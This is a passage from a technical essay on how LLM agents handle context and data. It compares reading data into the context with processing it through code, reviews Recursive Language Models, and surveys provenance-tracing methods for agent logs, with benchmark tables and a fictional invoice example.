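VISTA, the system in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026), turns each message and tool output into a block with an identifier. A dashboard in the context lists each block's type, size in tokens, recency and whether the agent has archived it, along with the remaining space. When the agent archives blocks, the scaffold moves their exact text to a file outside the context and leaves behind a handle with a short summary, the file's path and size, and a checksum. To recover the text, the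 agent reads the file, or only the part it needs. It can also archive a group of archived blocks under a single broader handle.

Xu and colleagues built the dashboard because a model can read what is in its context but can't easily tell how big it is. When they hid the dashboard from four models and asked each to estimate the total size, the median error ranged from 43% to 84%. With the dashboard visible, the error was zero. Size matters when an agent has to make room. If an agent no longer needs one large block but still needs many small ones, and can't tell them apart by size, it will tend to archive several small ones before it finds the large one.

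The system was tested on three sets of tasks: LOCA-Bench, which has 75 long tasks with heavy tool use; BrowseComp-Plus, which involves research across documents; and GAIA, which has shorter tasks. ReAct is a plain loop that keeps adding to the context. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| System | LOCA-Bench | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 22.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 |
| Claude Code | 42.7 | 52.0 | 73.9 |
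| VISTA without the dashboard | 37.3 | 50.0 | 68.5 |
| VISTA without recovery | 45.3 | 43.3 | 72.1 |
| VISTA | 50.7 | 58.0 | 73.3 |

VISTA solved six more of the 75 LOCA-Bench tasks than Claude Code, but did no better on GAIA, which puts less pressure on the context. The comparisons between versions of VISTA are more informative. On LOCA-Bench, adding the dashboard cut the number of times the agent archived material from 255 to 69 and raised the number of times it recovered material from 57 to 105. Removing recovery lowered performance most on BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent has to use documents it found much earlier. Rewording the archiving instructions or changing the dashboard's format made very little difference.

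These results support including size, address and exactness of copies in the table of media, since an agent works better when it has this information. They don't show that a block is the right unit for a trace. Xu and colleagues' blocks follow the scaffold's own divisions, which suit storage, but an agent that recovers one row from an archived block is using a smaller unit.

### Six cases

A file path and the file's contents are separate representational states. The path `reports/march.csv` represents a location, while the contents might represent a month of sales. Either can change without the other. A model with only the path can't answer a question about March sales, but it can use the path to read the file.

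Xu and colleagues give a proof of how much that ability is worth. Suppose an agent's history contains *N* independent blocks of *k* bits each, and its context has room for only *B* bits, which is less than *Nk*. After the agent has compressed the history, someone asks for the exact text of one block, picked at random. If the agent can't recover anything from outside the context, its chance of success is at most

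*B*/(*Nk*) + 1/*k*

With 100 blocks of 1,000 bits and room for 10,000 bits, the limit is about 10%. An agent with a path to every block always succeeds, provided the instruction, the paths and one recovered block all fit in the context.

The proof assumes that the file still holds what the agent put there, but an ordinary path doesn't guarantee this. In Put-That-There, an early system discussed in *Channels and Substrates*, a user pointed at a wall-sized display while saying "put that there", and the pointing gave "there" its meaning as they spoke. But a path gets its meaning only when a program opens it, which may be an hour after the model wrote it. The checksum in VISTA's handles helps because it is computed from the contents and will almost certainly no longer match if they change.

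Reading the same file twice creates two states in the context but no new state in the file. Suppose an agent reads a settings file at step 5 and again at step 30. If nothing edited the file between the reads, it stayed in one state, but the context now contains two copies, and compaction could remove either one. If something edited the file at step 20, the file has been in two states and the first copy in the context is out of date. Matching copies are good evidence that the file didn't change between the reads, but they aren't independent evidence that the settings are right.

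A truncated tool output is a separate state from the full output. A program might print 5,000 lines, and the scaffold might pass on the first 200. The full output may exist for only a moment, and the analyst may have to infer it, but it belongs in the trace because the missing lines could have changed what the agent did. A notice that 4,800 lines are missing also matters, because without it the model may take the 200 lines for the whole result. VISTA rejects a new result that doesn't fit and tells the agent so, instead of silently truncating it. But its archive stores what the model saw, so if the original source had already truncated the text, the agent recovers the same truncated text.

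An exit code of 0 is one state, and it means little without the command that produced it. The exit code is a number a program returns when it ends, and by convention 0 means success. But `grep`, a program that searches text, returns 0 when it finds a match, so for an agent searching for leftover errors, 0 means that some remain. Some test runners also return 0 when they find no tests to run. Zhang and Patel make a similar point about a mailbox, which lets you post a letter only if you know about postal systems.

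If the scaffold then writes "exit code 0" into the context, that text is a second state. A printed line such as "all tests passed" is another, and it can disagree with the exit code, for instance when a script prints the line and then crashes. If the scaffold doesn't pass the exit code to the model, only the scaffold can act on it.

A program that encodes a plan usually involves three states. Suppose an agent decides in its reasoning text to remove duplicate rows from a table before averaging a column, because the duplicates would distort the average. That text is the first state. The script the agent then writes is the second, and it may outlast the first. It preserves the order of the steps but not the reason for the order, unless the model adds a comment, so a later agent might swap the steps without seeing the harm. When the script runs, the current line and the values of the variables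 form the third state, which represents how far the work has got. A model can read the script as a plan and the computer can run it as instructions, but it is still one state, like the dividers, because nobody can change the plan in the file without changing the instructions.

The last case is a repository (a project's files and their saved earlier versions) that an agent has edited, with no description of the edits. The changed files are a representational state because programs can run them and the next agent can read them. The open booklet of speed cards is a good precedent, since Hutchins calls its configuration a memory for a decision as well as for speeds.

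As long as the earlier version exists, a program can compare it with the new one and print the *change*, and the printout is then a second state. Until somebody runs the comparison, the system has the information needed to work out the change but no separate state that represents it. If the agent overwrote the only copy of the earlier version, the change may be unrecoverable, even though the new files remain. In either case, the reason for an edit is often missing, as it is for the `+ 1` in the January repair.

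### How finely to divide

The counting rule doesn't specify how large a single state is. The failure message could count as one state or as three: the function's name, the 30 and the 31. Dividing it further, into tokens or single digits, isn't useful because a 3 on its own doesn't stand for anything in this task.

The choice of grain affects the findings. If compaction reduces the failure message to "the test of the day-counting function fails", an analyst who treats the message as one state may report that it survived in a shorter form, while an analyst who follows its three parts will report that the name survived and both numbers disappeared. If the analyst treats the entire context window as one state, the step from the failure message to the `+ 1` happens inside that state, so there is no transition between states to trace. A critic could fairly object that the analyst has settled the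 result in advance by choosing the grain.

Blomberg reports two views of system boundaries. Perry regards distributed cognition as a tool for analysing systems and calls their boundaries "artificially defined". Hutchins thought that the boundaries could be discovered, at "steep gradients in the density of interaction among media", and that they move as the task changes. Blomberg compares Hutchins's view with John Haugeland's proposal, based on Herbert Simon's work, to divide a system where its parts exchange little information and do so in a well-defined form.

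Hutchins's criterion works quite well at the edge of the context window. The model can draw on everything in the window at each step, but it reaches a file only through a tool call and its output, a narrow and well-defined route. The criterion is much less useful inside the window, where any part of the text can affect how the model processes any later part, and the activations where this happens don't appear in the log.

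Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, goes further and argues that representation itself makes an account of computation depend on the observer, so an objective account should define computation without it. That may be right about computation in general, but without representation there would be very little to trace. A record of bytes moving between programs couldn't distinguish the 31 that is the expected count from a 31 that is a line number, and the repair depends on that difference.

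The analyst chooses which item to trace, but can limit how much this choice affects the result. They should choose the item based on the question, before reading the run. If the question is whether the edit depended on the numbers, the numbers must be separate states. The analyst should then split a state wherever something in the system could change, drop or use one part without the other. For example, compaction can keep the function's name and lose the 31, so the name and the number should be separate states. The digits of 31 can stay together because nothing in the run is likely to separate them.

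Repeating the trace at a finer grain also helps show which results depend on the grain. The order of events should stay the same, as should the answer to a specific question such as whether the 31 was in the context when the model wrote the edit. The number of states, the number of re-encodings and the percentage of information that survived can all change a great deal, so anyone comparing two scaffolds on these figures has to divide both in the same way. VISTA's archived groups would be a poor unit for this because one might contain four tool outputs and the next only one.

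## A worked trace: the same data sent through the model and through code

The invoices in this example are fictional, the token counts are estimates, and no agent ran the task. A company keeps a file, `invoices.csv`, with 10,000 rows of about 20 tokens each. A typical row is `INV-04417,Harlow Ltd,2026-02-13,1840.00,unpaid`, which gives the invoice number, customer, due date, amount and status. On 30 June 2026 someone asks an agent for the total of all unpaid invoices more than 90 days overdue. Since 1 April is 90 days before 30 June, the agent needs the unpaid rows with a due date of 31 March or earlier. The 412 matching invoices total $618,204.50.

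The agent can get this total in two ways. In route A, the rows enter the context window as text and the model adds them up. In route B, the model writes a short program and the rows stay in a variable. Each line of the tables below is one state, except that a tool output and its exact copy in the context window share a line. The token column counts what each step adds, excluding the instructions and the user's request.

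### Route A: the model reads the rows

| Medium | Content | Operation | Performed by | Dropped | New tokens | Where an error could enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 10,000 rows | Export, before the run | Accounting software | Whatever the export omits | 0 | Outside this trace |
| Tool-call arguments | The path `invoices.csv` | Writing a request to read the file | Model | Nothing | 30 | Copying: a mistyped path, which usually fails visibly |
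| Tool output in the context window | The text of all 10,000 rows | Reading the file and passing it on | File reader and scaffold | Nothing, if the rows fit | 200,000 | Truncation: missing rows |
| Reasoning text | 412 invoice numbers and amounts | Checking each date and status, and writing out the matches | Model | 9,588 rows, and the customer, date and status of the rest | 5,000 | Copying: a missed row, an extra row or a wrong digit |
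| Reasoning text | Running totals, ending in 618204.50 | Adding | Model | The invoice numbers | 4,000 | Arithmetic: a wrong sum, which carries into every later total |
| Message to the user | "$618,204.50" | Writing the answer | Model | The list and the running totals | 20 | Copying: a wrong digit |

Route A takes about 209,000 tokens, nearly all of them for the rows. If the user asks a second question about the file, the scaffold sends the rows to the model again.

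The amount on invoice 4417 appears as 1840.00 in the file, the context window and the model's list. It is then added to a running total and no longer appears separately. The model retyped the amount for the list, and could have written 1480.00 by mistake.

Small error rates matter over this many rows. Suppose the model judges each row correctly 99.99% of the time and gets each addition right 99.9% of the time, and that its errors are independent. Then the chance of a run with no errors is

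0.9999^10,000 × 0.999^412 ≈ 0.37 × 0.66 ≈ 0.24

A real model might also write only an answer, without the list or the running totals. The log would then contain 10,000 rows and one number, so a reader couldn't tell whether a wrong total came from an error in selecting the rows or in adding them up.

Models can get much shorter sums wrong. *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on answering questions about tables, describes a model that had the right 14 numbers but summed them to 48,154 instead of about 51,596. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes, but they would still have to read the 200,000 tokens.

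### Route B: the model writes a program

The model doesn't yet know what the columns are called, so it begins by loading the table and printing the first five rows:

```python
import pandas as pd
table = pd.read_csv("invoices.csv")
print(table.head())
```

With the column names in its context, it writes the second part:

```python
due = pd.to_datetime(table["due"])
late = (table["status"] == "unpaid") & (due < "2026-04-01")
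print(table.loc[late, "amount"].sum())
```

| Medium | Content | Operation | Performed by | Dropped | New tokens | Where an error could enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 10,000 rows | Export, before the run | Accounting software | Whatever the export omits | 0 | Outside this trace |
| Tool-call arguments | The first part of the program | Writing code | Model | Nothing | 40 | A coding mistake, which usually fails visibly |
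| Program variable `table` | 10,000 rows | Reading the file | Python | Formatting, such as the last zero of 1840.00 | 0 | Conversion: an amount stored as text |
| Tool output in the context window | Column names and five rows | Printing and passing on | Python and scaffold | 9,995 rows | 120 | The five rows may not be typical |
| Tool-call arguments | The second part of the program | Writing code | Model | Nothing | 70 | A wrong column, date or condition |
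| Program variable `late` | 10,000 true-or-false marks, 412 of them true | Comparing dates and statuses | Python | Why each other row failed | 0 | None, if the conditions are right |
| Program memory | The total | Adding 412 amounts | Python | The separate amounts | 0 | Arithmetic: rounding far below a cent |
| Tool output in the context window | `618204.5` | Printing and passing on | Python and scaffold | Nothing that matters here | 10 | None likely |
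| Message to the user | "$618,204.50" | Writing the answer | Model | The program | 20 | Copying: a wrong digit |

Route B takes about 260 tokens, roughly 1/800 as many as route A. The amount for invoice 4417 never enters the context window unless that invoice is among the first five rows. Python does the addition, but the model still determines what gets added.

In route A, the model can misread one row and get the next one right. The program applies the same rule to every row, so a wrong rule can affect hundreds of them. Suppose the first five rows all have the status "paid" or "unpaid", but 30 later rows say "Unpaid" with a capital letter. Python treats "Unpaid" as a different word, so the program leaves those rows out without warning. A model reading the rows would probably have included them. The agent could guard against this by printing the list of distinct statuses, which would take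 only a few tokens. *ASTRA* also includes an error of this type, in which a system asked to count the rows with an empty field didn't apply that condition and counted all 46 rows instead of 26.

Route B is easier to check afterwards because anyone with the file and the program can run the calculation again and get the same total, or change the date and see the effect. The log can't show whether the five printed rows influenced the second part of the program. Testing that would take a rerun without those rows.

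The evidence favours code for this kind of task, but not for every use of a table. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) compared direct answers with answers from model-written code. When Mistral-large answered directly, it got 34.5% of filtering questions and 46.0% of aggregation questions exactly right. With code, it got 62.7% and 65.4%. But when the task was only to extract a value, direct answers did better, at 86.9% against 67.1% with code. If the user had asked for the due date of one invoice in a short table, writing a program might have made an error more likely.

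The estimate of 110 tokens for the program may be low. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model solved all 1,200 aggregation tasks by writing code, using an average of 1,260 output tokens per task. A Gemma model averaged 209. Even at 1,260 tokens, route B would total less than 1% of route A.

In route B, the model's last step is to copy the total into its message, and it can also make a mistake here. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, whose remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the tool's answer. A seven-digit total is much easier to copy, but the model could still miscopy it.

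An analyst can't always tell from a scaffold's settings which route an agent took. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Code execution tool*, Claude decides whether to run code. It generally does so for data analysis and calculations with many steps, and answers simple arithmetic directly. In newer versions of the tool, Python variables can persist between requests that reuse the same container, the isolated environment where the code runs. If a request starts a new container, `table` is gone and the program has to read the file again.

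### Anthropic's account of code execution with MCP

The 10,000 rows and the five printed ones come from an example in Anthropic's November 2025 post on code execution with MCP. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that fetches a document. Anthropic recommends that agents write programs to call these tools, so that intermediate results don't all have to pass through the context window.

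In one of the post's examples, a user asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer record in Salesforce, a sales database. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript enters the model's context as the output of the first tool, and the model then writes it out again as an argument for the second. Anthropic estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting, and warns that models may make mistakes when copying large documents.

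In the code version, a program stores the transcript in a variable and passes it to the second tool. The task doesn't require the model to change any of the transcript, so retyping it would only use extra tokens and risk errors. But the model loses the chance to notice that it has fetched the wrong meeting, unless the program prints a few lines of the transcript.

The post also gives a case in which token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000, a saving of 98.7%. This saving comes from loading fewer tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and what arguments it takes. Many scaffolds load every definition at the start, but in Anthropic's alternative each definition is a file, and the agent opens only the ones it needs. The saving therefore doesn't measure the effect of keeping a transcript or a table in a variable.

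Personal data can follow a similar route. Anthropic describes an agent that copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce. The MCP client, the part of the scaffold that connects to the servers, replaces each email address, phone number and name with a placeholder before the data reaches the model. The client keeps a lookup table of the real values and restores them when the agent uses the placeholders in a later tool call. The real email address goes from the spreadsheet to Salesforce, while the context window contains only its placeholder.

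The placeholder works like a file path that the model can pass on but can't open. It protects the data better than a variable would, because a stray `print` would put the variable's contents into the context. It also limits what the agent can do. For example, the model can't detect a misspelt domain in an address from a placeholder. The protection also depends on the client recognising personal data wherever it occurs, including in a free-text notes column.

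All these cases are Anthropic's illustrations, not a controlled experiment. It doesn't compare success rates for the same tasks with and without code. It also acknowledges that running model-written programs safely requires isolation, resource limits and monitoring. According to the third-party summary *advanced tool use*, a later Anthropic post gives a smaller saving of 37% on complex tasks, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297.

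### What controlled comparisons found in 2026

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) is the closest test of the two routes. Rai registered the main analysis in advance, built a simulated workplace with 42 tools for jobs such as billing, logs and customer records, and gave three models the same 119 tasks. Many tasks involved looking something up in one system and using it in another, or totalling records. A checker inspected the final state of the simulated workplace, so a model couldn't pass just by claiming success.

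| Model | Success, direct calls | Tokens per task | Success, code | Tokens per task | Success, code without return descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 26,602 | 99.2% | 4,362 | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 16,779 | 89.1% | 5,112 | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 74,608 | 55.5% | 7,553 | 16.0% |

Code used 70 to 90% fewer tokens. It also clearly raised the success rate for Qwen and Nemotron, while Gemma's small gain could be chance. The last column is the most useful for the invoice example. In the main test, each tool came with a short description of what it returns, such as whether the result is a list and what its fields are called. Without these descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with direct calls. A model can see how a result is laid out once it is in its context, but has to know or guess the layout when writing a program in advance.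 In route B, the five printed rows show the layout.

Rai wrote the descriptions by hand, and the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, so the size of the effect could be quite different with real tools. The models also ran with reasoning turned off.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with direct calls for 14 models. Code did as well or better for 11 of them. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost 20 to 27 percentage points with code, mainly because they wrote the two characters `\n` where their programs needed a line break. The models made this mistake when turning their plans into program text, before any data had moved.

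Their tasks are a weaker test of passing data through variables. The tools were stand-ins that only recorded their arguments, so in a chain of calls the model had to work out each intermediate value itself and write it into the program. The results show that most of these models can express tool calls as code, but a better score here isn't evidence that data is more likely to stay intact in a variable.

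The savings also depend on the task. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) limited Claude Code and Codex to a single tool for running code, and compared the cost with that of the cheapest alternative set of tools. On computation tasks, the cost was 24.6% lower for Claude Code and 6.7% lower for Codex, though the Codex difference could be chance. On repairs to existing software, it was 19.9% lower for Codex but 14.4% higher for Claude Code, though the Claude Code difference could be chance. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points. An agent that has to write a Python script for every edit uses extra tokens to write it, and a repair involves many small edits but no large table to keep out of the context. Yang and colleagues also point out that the industry posts reporting 98 to 99% savings include no benchmark.

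*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports another drawback of code, which is that the model may leave out a branch, meaning an instruction for what to do if an intermediate result comes out a certain way. In tests of three OpenAI models on tasks that used real MCP servers, code reduced tokens, time and the number of turns, and produced results of mostly similar quality. It did worse on some tasks involving three servers, however, because the model had omitted a branch. An agent that reads each result before choosing its next step has a chance to adapt, whereas a program can only adapt in ways its author thought of. The agent can still write another program if the output reveals the problem.

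### Recursive Language Models

In route B, the table stays outside the context window but the user's request is inside it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep the whole prompt outside as well. A Recursive Language Model (RLM) is a scaffold around an ordinary model, and works as follows:

1. The scaffold stores the entire prompt as a variable in a Python session. The prompt may be millions of tokens long.
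2. The model receives a short description of the variable, including its length and how to access parts of it.
3. The model writes code that inspects, searches or splits the prompt. This code can also call a language model on any piece of it and store the reply in another variable.
4. The scaffold runs the code. It adds the code and a shortened version of anything printed to the model's context.
5. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer, either directly or by naming a variable that contains it.

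If the context has room for *K* tokens and each round adds at most *c*, the main model gets about *K*/*c* rounds. Each round can start any number of further model calls, because the program can make them in a loop. The answer can also be longer than the model could write in one reply, because the program can assemble it from many replies.

The further calls let an RLM process text that a simple rule can't handle. Suppose the invoice file also had a notes column and the user wanted to exclude invoices that the customer disputes. Comparing dates wouldn't find a note saying "they claim the second pallet never arrived". An RLM could use Python to narrow the table to 412 rows, pass the notes to a model in batches, store its judgements in a variable, and then use Python to add up the remaining amounts.

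Zhang and colleagues tested the design on four kinds of task. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about large bodies of code. BrowseComp-Plus requires research across 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires labelling nearly every entry in a long list and aggregating the labels, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing pairs of entries. The figures below, from a 2026 revision of the paper, are for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the further calls. "Depth 0" means the code can't call a model. At depth 1 it can call an ordinary model, and at depth 3 it can call RLMs that can start others.

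| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
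| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit in its context window. Most of the gain there seems to come from putting the input where a program can search it. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better than any RLM once its input was in a file. Model calls from inside the code mattered more on the two OOLONG tasks, which require interpreting each entry. OOLONG-Pairs had only 20 questions, and CodeQA and OOLONG had only 50 each, so differences of a few points mean little.

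The design adds a new kind of failure, confusing a variable with its contents. Qwen3-Coder, another model whose runs were collected as training data, misused the command for giving a direct answer in 16% of turns, often confusing it with the command for returning a variable. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar failure from a reproduction of the work. Asked for a number, the system computed an answer, but in the last re-encoding the model, Kimi K2, returned a line of Python that would have printed the number instead of the number itself.

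Wang's results also suggest that the design can hurt performance when a model could have read the input directly. On OOLONG inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone and 60.0% as an RLM. On a simple search for one hidden item, DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 100% to 85%, and its average time rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. DeepSeek improved from 0% to 42.1% on OOLONG, but Wang found that it had scored zero because it failed to put the answers it found in the required format. Each comparison used 20 samples and a single run.

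*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up from Apple, questions how much the recursion contributes. It compares RLMs with and without further model calls. With GPT-5, removing the calls raised the score from 59.5 to 65.2 on CodeQA and from 86.0 to 89.7 on BrowseComp-Plus, but lowered it slightly on OOLONG. With Qwen3-Coder, the calls helped on all three. Generating eight candidate runs and choosing among them by agreement, stated confidence and length improved the results further, by up to 22.6 points. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that RLMs often solve a task in plain Python without calling a model on the pieces. To make the comparison with its own agents fair, the paper restricts the code so that all the actual work has to go through model calls.

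Keeping the prompt in a variable isn't always the best way to handle a long task either. *Context Language Models* (2026) compared several methods on BrowseComp-Plus, using a Qwen model with a 32,000-token context. The strongest existing method was Codex-style summarisation, which did better than an RLM, and the paper's own method beat both with 59.4%. One of the RLM researchers has since helped build the design into a fuller scaffold, *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which combines a persistent Python session with saved histories, memories and agents that message one another. They report that the score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, rose from 30% to 95.5%. Because the scaffold combines so many parts, that result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variables.

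## How to show that one state came from another

The invoice tables could list which state produced which because the run was fictional. With a real run, the analyst has to work this out from a log, which shows only the order of events. An agent may read a settings file at step 5 and run tests at step 6 that the settings don't affect. At step 40, it may use a customer number it last saw at step 3.

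Researchers usually record such connections in a provenance graph. Its nodes are the items and events of a run, and each edge gives the relation between two of them. Wang and colleagues define nine types of edge and deliberately leave out "came before". Each node carries its own time, so neighbouring steps stay unconnected until somebody finds another reason to connect them. Three of the nine types matter most for following one item:

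- *Use*: the scaffold supplied the item to a step.
- *Derive*: one item's content came from transforming another's, for example by copying, extracting or summarising it.
- *Depend-on*: the step would have gone differently if the item had been absent or different.

In the January repair, the model's edit used everything in the context window, including the general instructions, because the scaffold sent all of it. The edit probably depended on very little of that text. A scaffold can log Use directly, but Wang and colleagues point out that Depend-on never appears in a log, so someone has to infer it. They also warn against relying on what the agent reports. If the model writes "based on the test output, I'll add a day", that sentence is also a product of the run, and the edit may not have depended on the test output.

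To link two states, an analyst can look for a shared identifier or similar content, or can alter the earlier state, rerun the agent, and check whether the later state changes. Matching identifiers produces few false links but misses many real ones. Comparing content finds more links, but more of them are wrong. Only a rerun tests whether the later state depends on the earlier one, and it takes the most resources.

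### Shared identifiers

Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, describe a system that builds a provenance graph from a finished log. For each tool output, AgentTrails collects keys, which are strings that identify the output, such as a file name, a storage number or a web address. It then looks for those keys in the arguments of later tool calls. If *e*ⱼ is an output of call *j*, K(*e*ⱼ) is its set of keys, and refs(*c*ᵢ) is the set of things that call *i* names, the rule is

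*e*ⱼ → *c*ᵢ if K(*e*ⱼ) ∩ refs(*c*ᵢ) ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*

The system adds a link when the two sets have at least one key in common and the output came first.

One of their examples is a physics task about a hypothetical hydrogen atom whose electron has spin 3/2 instead of 1/2. The agent has to find the frequency of the hyperfine transition, a jump between two closely spaced energy levels. The log shows a single sequence of tool calls, but the graph shows which results each calculation depends on. One calculation takes the physical constants, the magnetic factors of the electron and the proton, and the value of the wavefunction at the nucleus, and gives the hyperfine constant *A*. The graph then branches into two calculations that use *A*, one for the energy shift of each level. Both shifts are used for the transition frequency and the plots. Someone checking the answer can see from the graph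 that a mistake in *A* would affect everything after it.

The rule misses any dependence that leaves no identifier. AgentTrails therefore also looks for shared values, column names and search terms, and stores these matches as candidate links. A language model may then propose changes to the graph, and the system keeps exact links, candidate links and the model's changes distinct.

The rule can also produce false links. Suppose an agent writes `notes.md` at step 5, overwrites it at step 9 and reads it at step 12. Both outputs share the same key, the file name, so the rule links both to step 12, although the file then held only the contents from step 9. A checksum or version number would distinguish the two versions. A false link can also arise when a call names a file but doesn't depend on its contents, as when an agent deletes `draft.txt` no matter what is in it.

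Wu and colleagues annotated 10 traces by hand, with 234 dependency links, to measure how often the system is right. They call the early results promising but give no accuracy figures. A shared identifier is good evidence that a later call referred to an earlier output and, if ordinary code then opened the file or variable, that the content arrived. It doesn't show that the content affected what the agent did.

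### Similar content

Identifiers don't help when a model restates something in its own words. For these cases, *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) matches each sentence an agent writes with the most similar passage in its input. It compares meanings with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to words or sentences so that similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of two embeddings is close to 1 when the meanings are close.

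The method begins by searching each input document for the stretch of words, or window, that best matches the sentence. For a sentence *s* and a window *w*, the score is

score(*w*) = √len(*w*) × (1/|*s*|) × Σₜ maxᵤ cos(*t*, *u*)

For each word in the sentence, the system finds its similarity to the closest match in the window. It averages these similarities and multiplies the average by the square root of the window's length. If a four-word sentence has best matches of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in a nine-word window, the score is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25.

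The system then compares the whole sentence with the best window from each document and picks the document with the highest similarity. It uses that similarity as its confidence in the source and assigns the remainder to the model's own knowledge. If the similarity is 0.72, the sentence counts as 72% from the document and 28% from the model.

Both numbers are less reliable than they look. Both factors in the score can only grow as a window gets longer, so the result depends on how the search limits the length. Hou and colleagues put the average window at about the length of the sentence. A loose paraphrase also lowers the similarity, so rewording will look like knowledge that the model supplied.

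Comparing words directly works much worse. "Invoices must be settled inside 30 days" and "Payment is due within a month" mean nearly the same thing but share no words. Hou and colleagues tried two word-matching measures on 71 annotated sentences from a model's answers to Chinese questions, written with web pages in the model's context. One measure scored below its published threshold for a match on 69 of the 71 sentences, and the other did on 67.

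The test of the embedding method used three other models' answers to the same questions, with 63 to 70 sentences per model. The method identified the type of source correctly for 79%, 72% and 66% of the sentences. This was a fairly easy test, since the method only had to choose among three types (the user's prompt, the web and the model itself) and didn't have to find the right passage. In longer sessions assembled from the same material, accuracy was between 55% and 63%.

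The typical error is a chance match. When the researchers compared each sentence with every line of every document, accuracy dropped to between 41% and 57%. A web page had 1,000 to 6,000 sentences and the user's prompt had two or three, so the page usually contained the closest match by chance. Picking one window per document before comparing reduces this bias.

Shared topics can also cause wrong matches, because a question resembles the page that answers it. In 7 of 10 test sessions, the user's question was a closer match than the web page, and the system never detected that the page was in use. Similarity can show that two states share content, and the log can show which came first. Together they make it plausible that one state came from the other, but the content may have reached both from another source.

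### Influence that leaves no content behind

An earlier state can also change what an agent does without any of its content appearing later. Security researchers have studied this most closely, because they want to know whether untrusted material affected a sensitive action. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built an auditing system called NeuroTaint that looks for three kinds of flow:

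- Explicit content propagation carries content over, perhaps reworded. An agent reads a forecast of rain at 3 p.m. and tells the user to expect a wet afternoon.
- Implicit control influence affects a choice without carrying content over. The agent reads the same forecast and reserves an indoor table instead of an outdoor one. The booking doesn't mention the weather.
- Asynchronous provenance reuse crosses into a later session. On Monday the agent saves a note that the user is vegetarian, and on Friday a new session retrieves the note and picks a restaurant.

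The last kind overlaps with the others, because a saved note can supply words or affect a choice. Unlike the others, it involves a gap in the log, which an auditor can bridge only if the system stores the note's origin with the note.

Cai and colleagues define influence on a choice by comparing the actual run with a second run, in which they replace the earlier result with neutral content and let the agent continue. The earlier result influenced the choice if the later tool call disappears or its arguments change in the second run.

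NeuroTaint first checks whether content from the source appears in a later call. One method appends a unique string to the source, and if that string turns up in the call, the link is close to certain. NeuroTaint also searches for shared wording and similar meaning. If it finds nothing, it replaces the source with a placeholder such as "No relevant information found" and has a language model predict, without rerunning the agent, whether the agent would still have made the call.

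The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which included a flow, across 20 agent frameworks. It found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real, for an F1 score of 0.928. FIDES, an earlier system that labels data and applies rules about where it may go, scored 0.522. FIDES treats a route from the source to the action as strong evidence of a flow, so it raised 106 false alarms, compared with NeuroTaint's 16.

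The gap probably overstates how much better NeuroTaint would do elsewhere. Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow their system looks for, while FIDES is meant to enforce rules during a run. A scenario also counted as containing a flow if its design included one, whether or not a rerun would have confirmed it. Most of NeuroTaint's false alarms involved material on the same topic, or facts the model could have known anyway.

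### Running the agent again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from something that merely accompanied it by reading a finished log. They want researchers to run the alternative. A counterfactual rerun goes like this:

1. Choose the link, and decide beforehand what would count as a change in the later state.
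2. Restore the run to the point just after the earlier state, including the files and program variables as well as the context.
3. Change the earlier state and nothing else.
4. Let the agent continue, and record the later state.
5. Repeat the rerun, both with the change and without it, and compare the results.

For the January repair, the analyst could change the failure message from "30, expected 31" to "30, expected 32". If the model now adds 2 to the count, its edit depended on the numbers. Replacing the number is better than deleting the message, because getting no test output is unusual and may itself make the agent behave oddly. Mahale (2026) rejects plain removal for this reason in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*.

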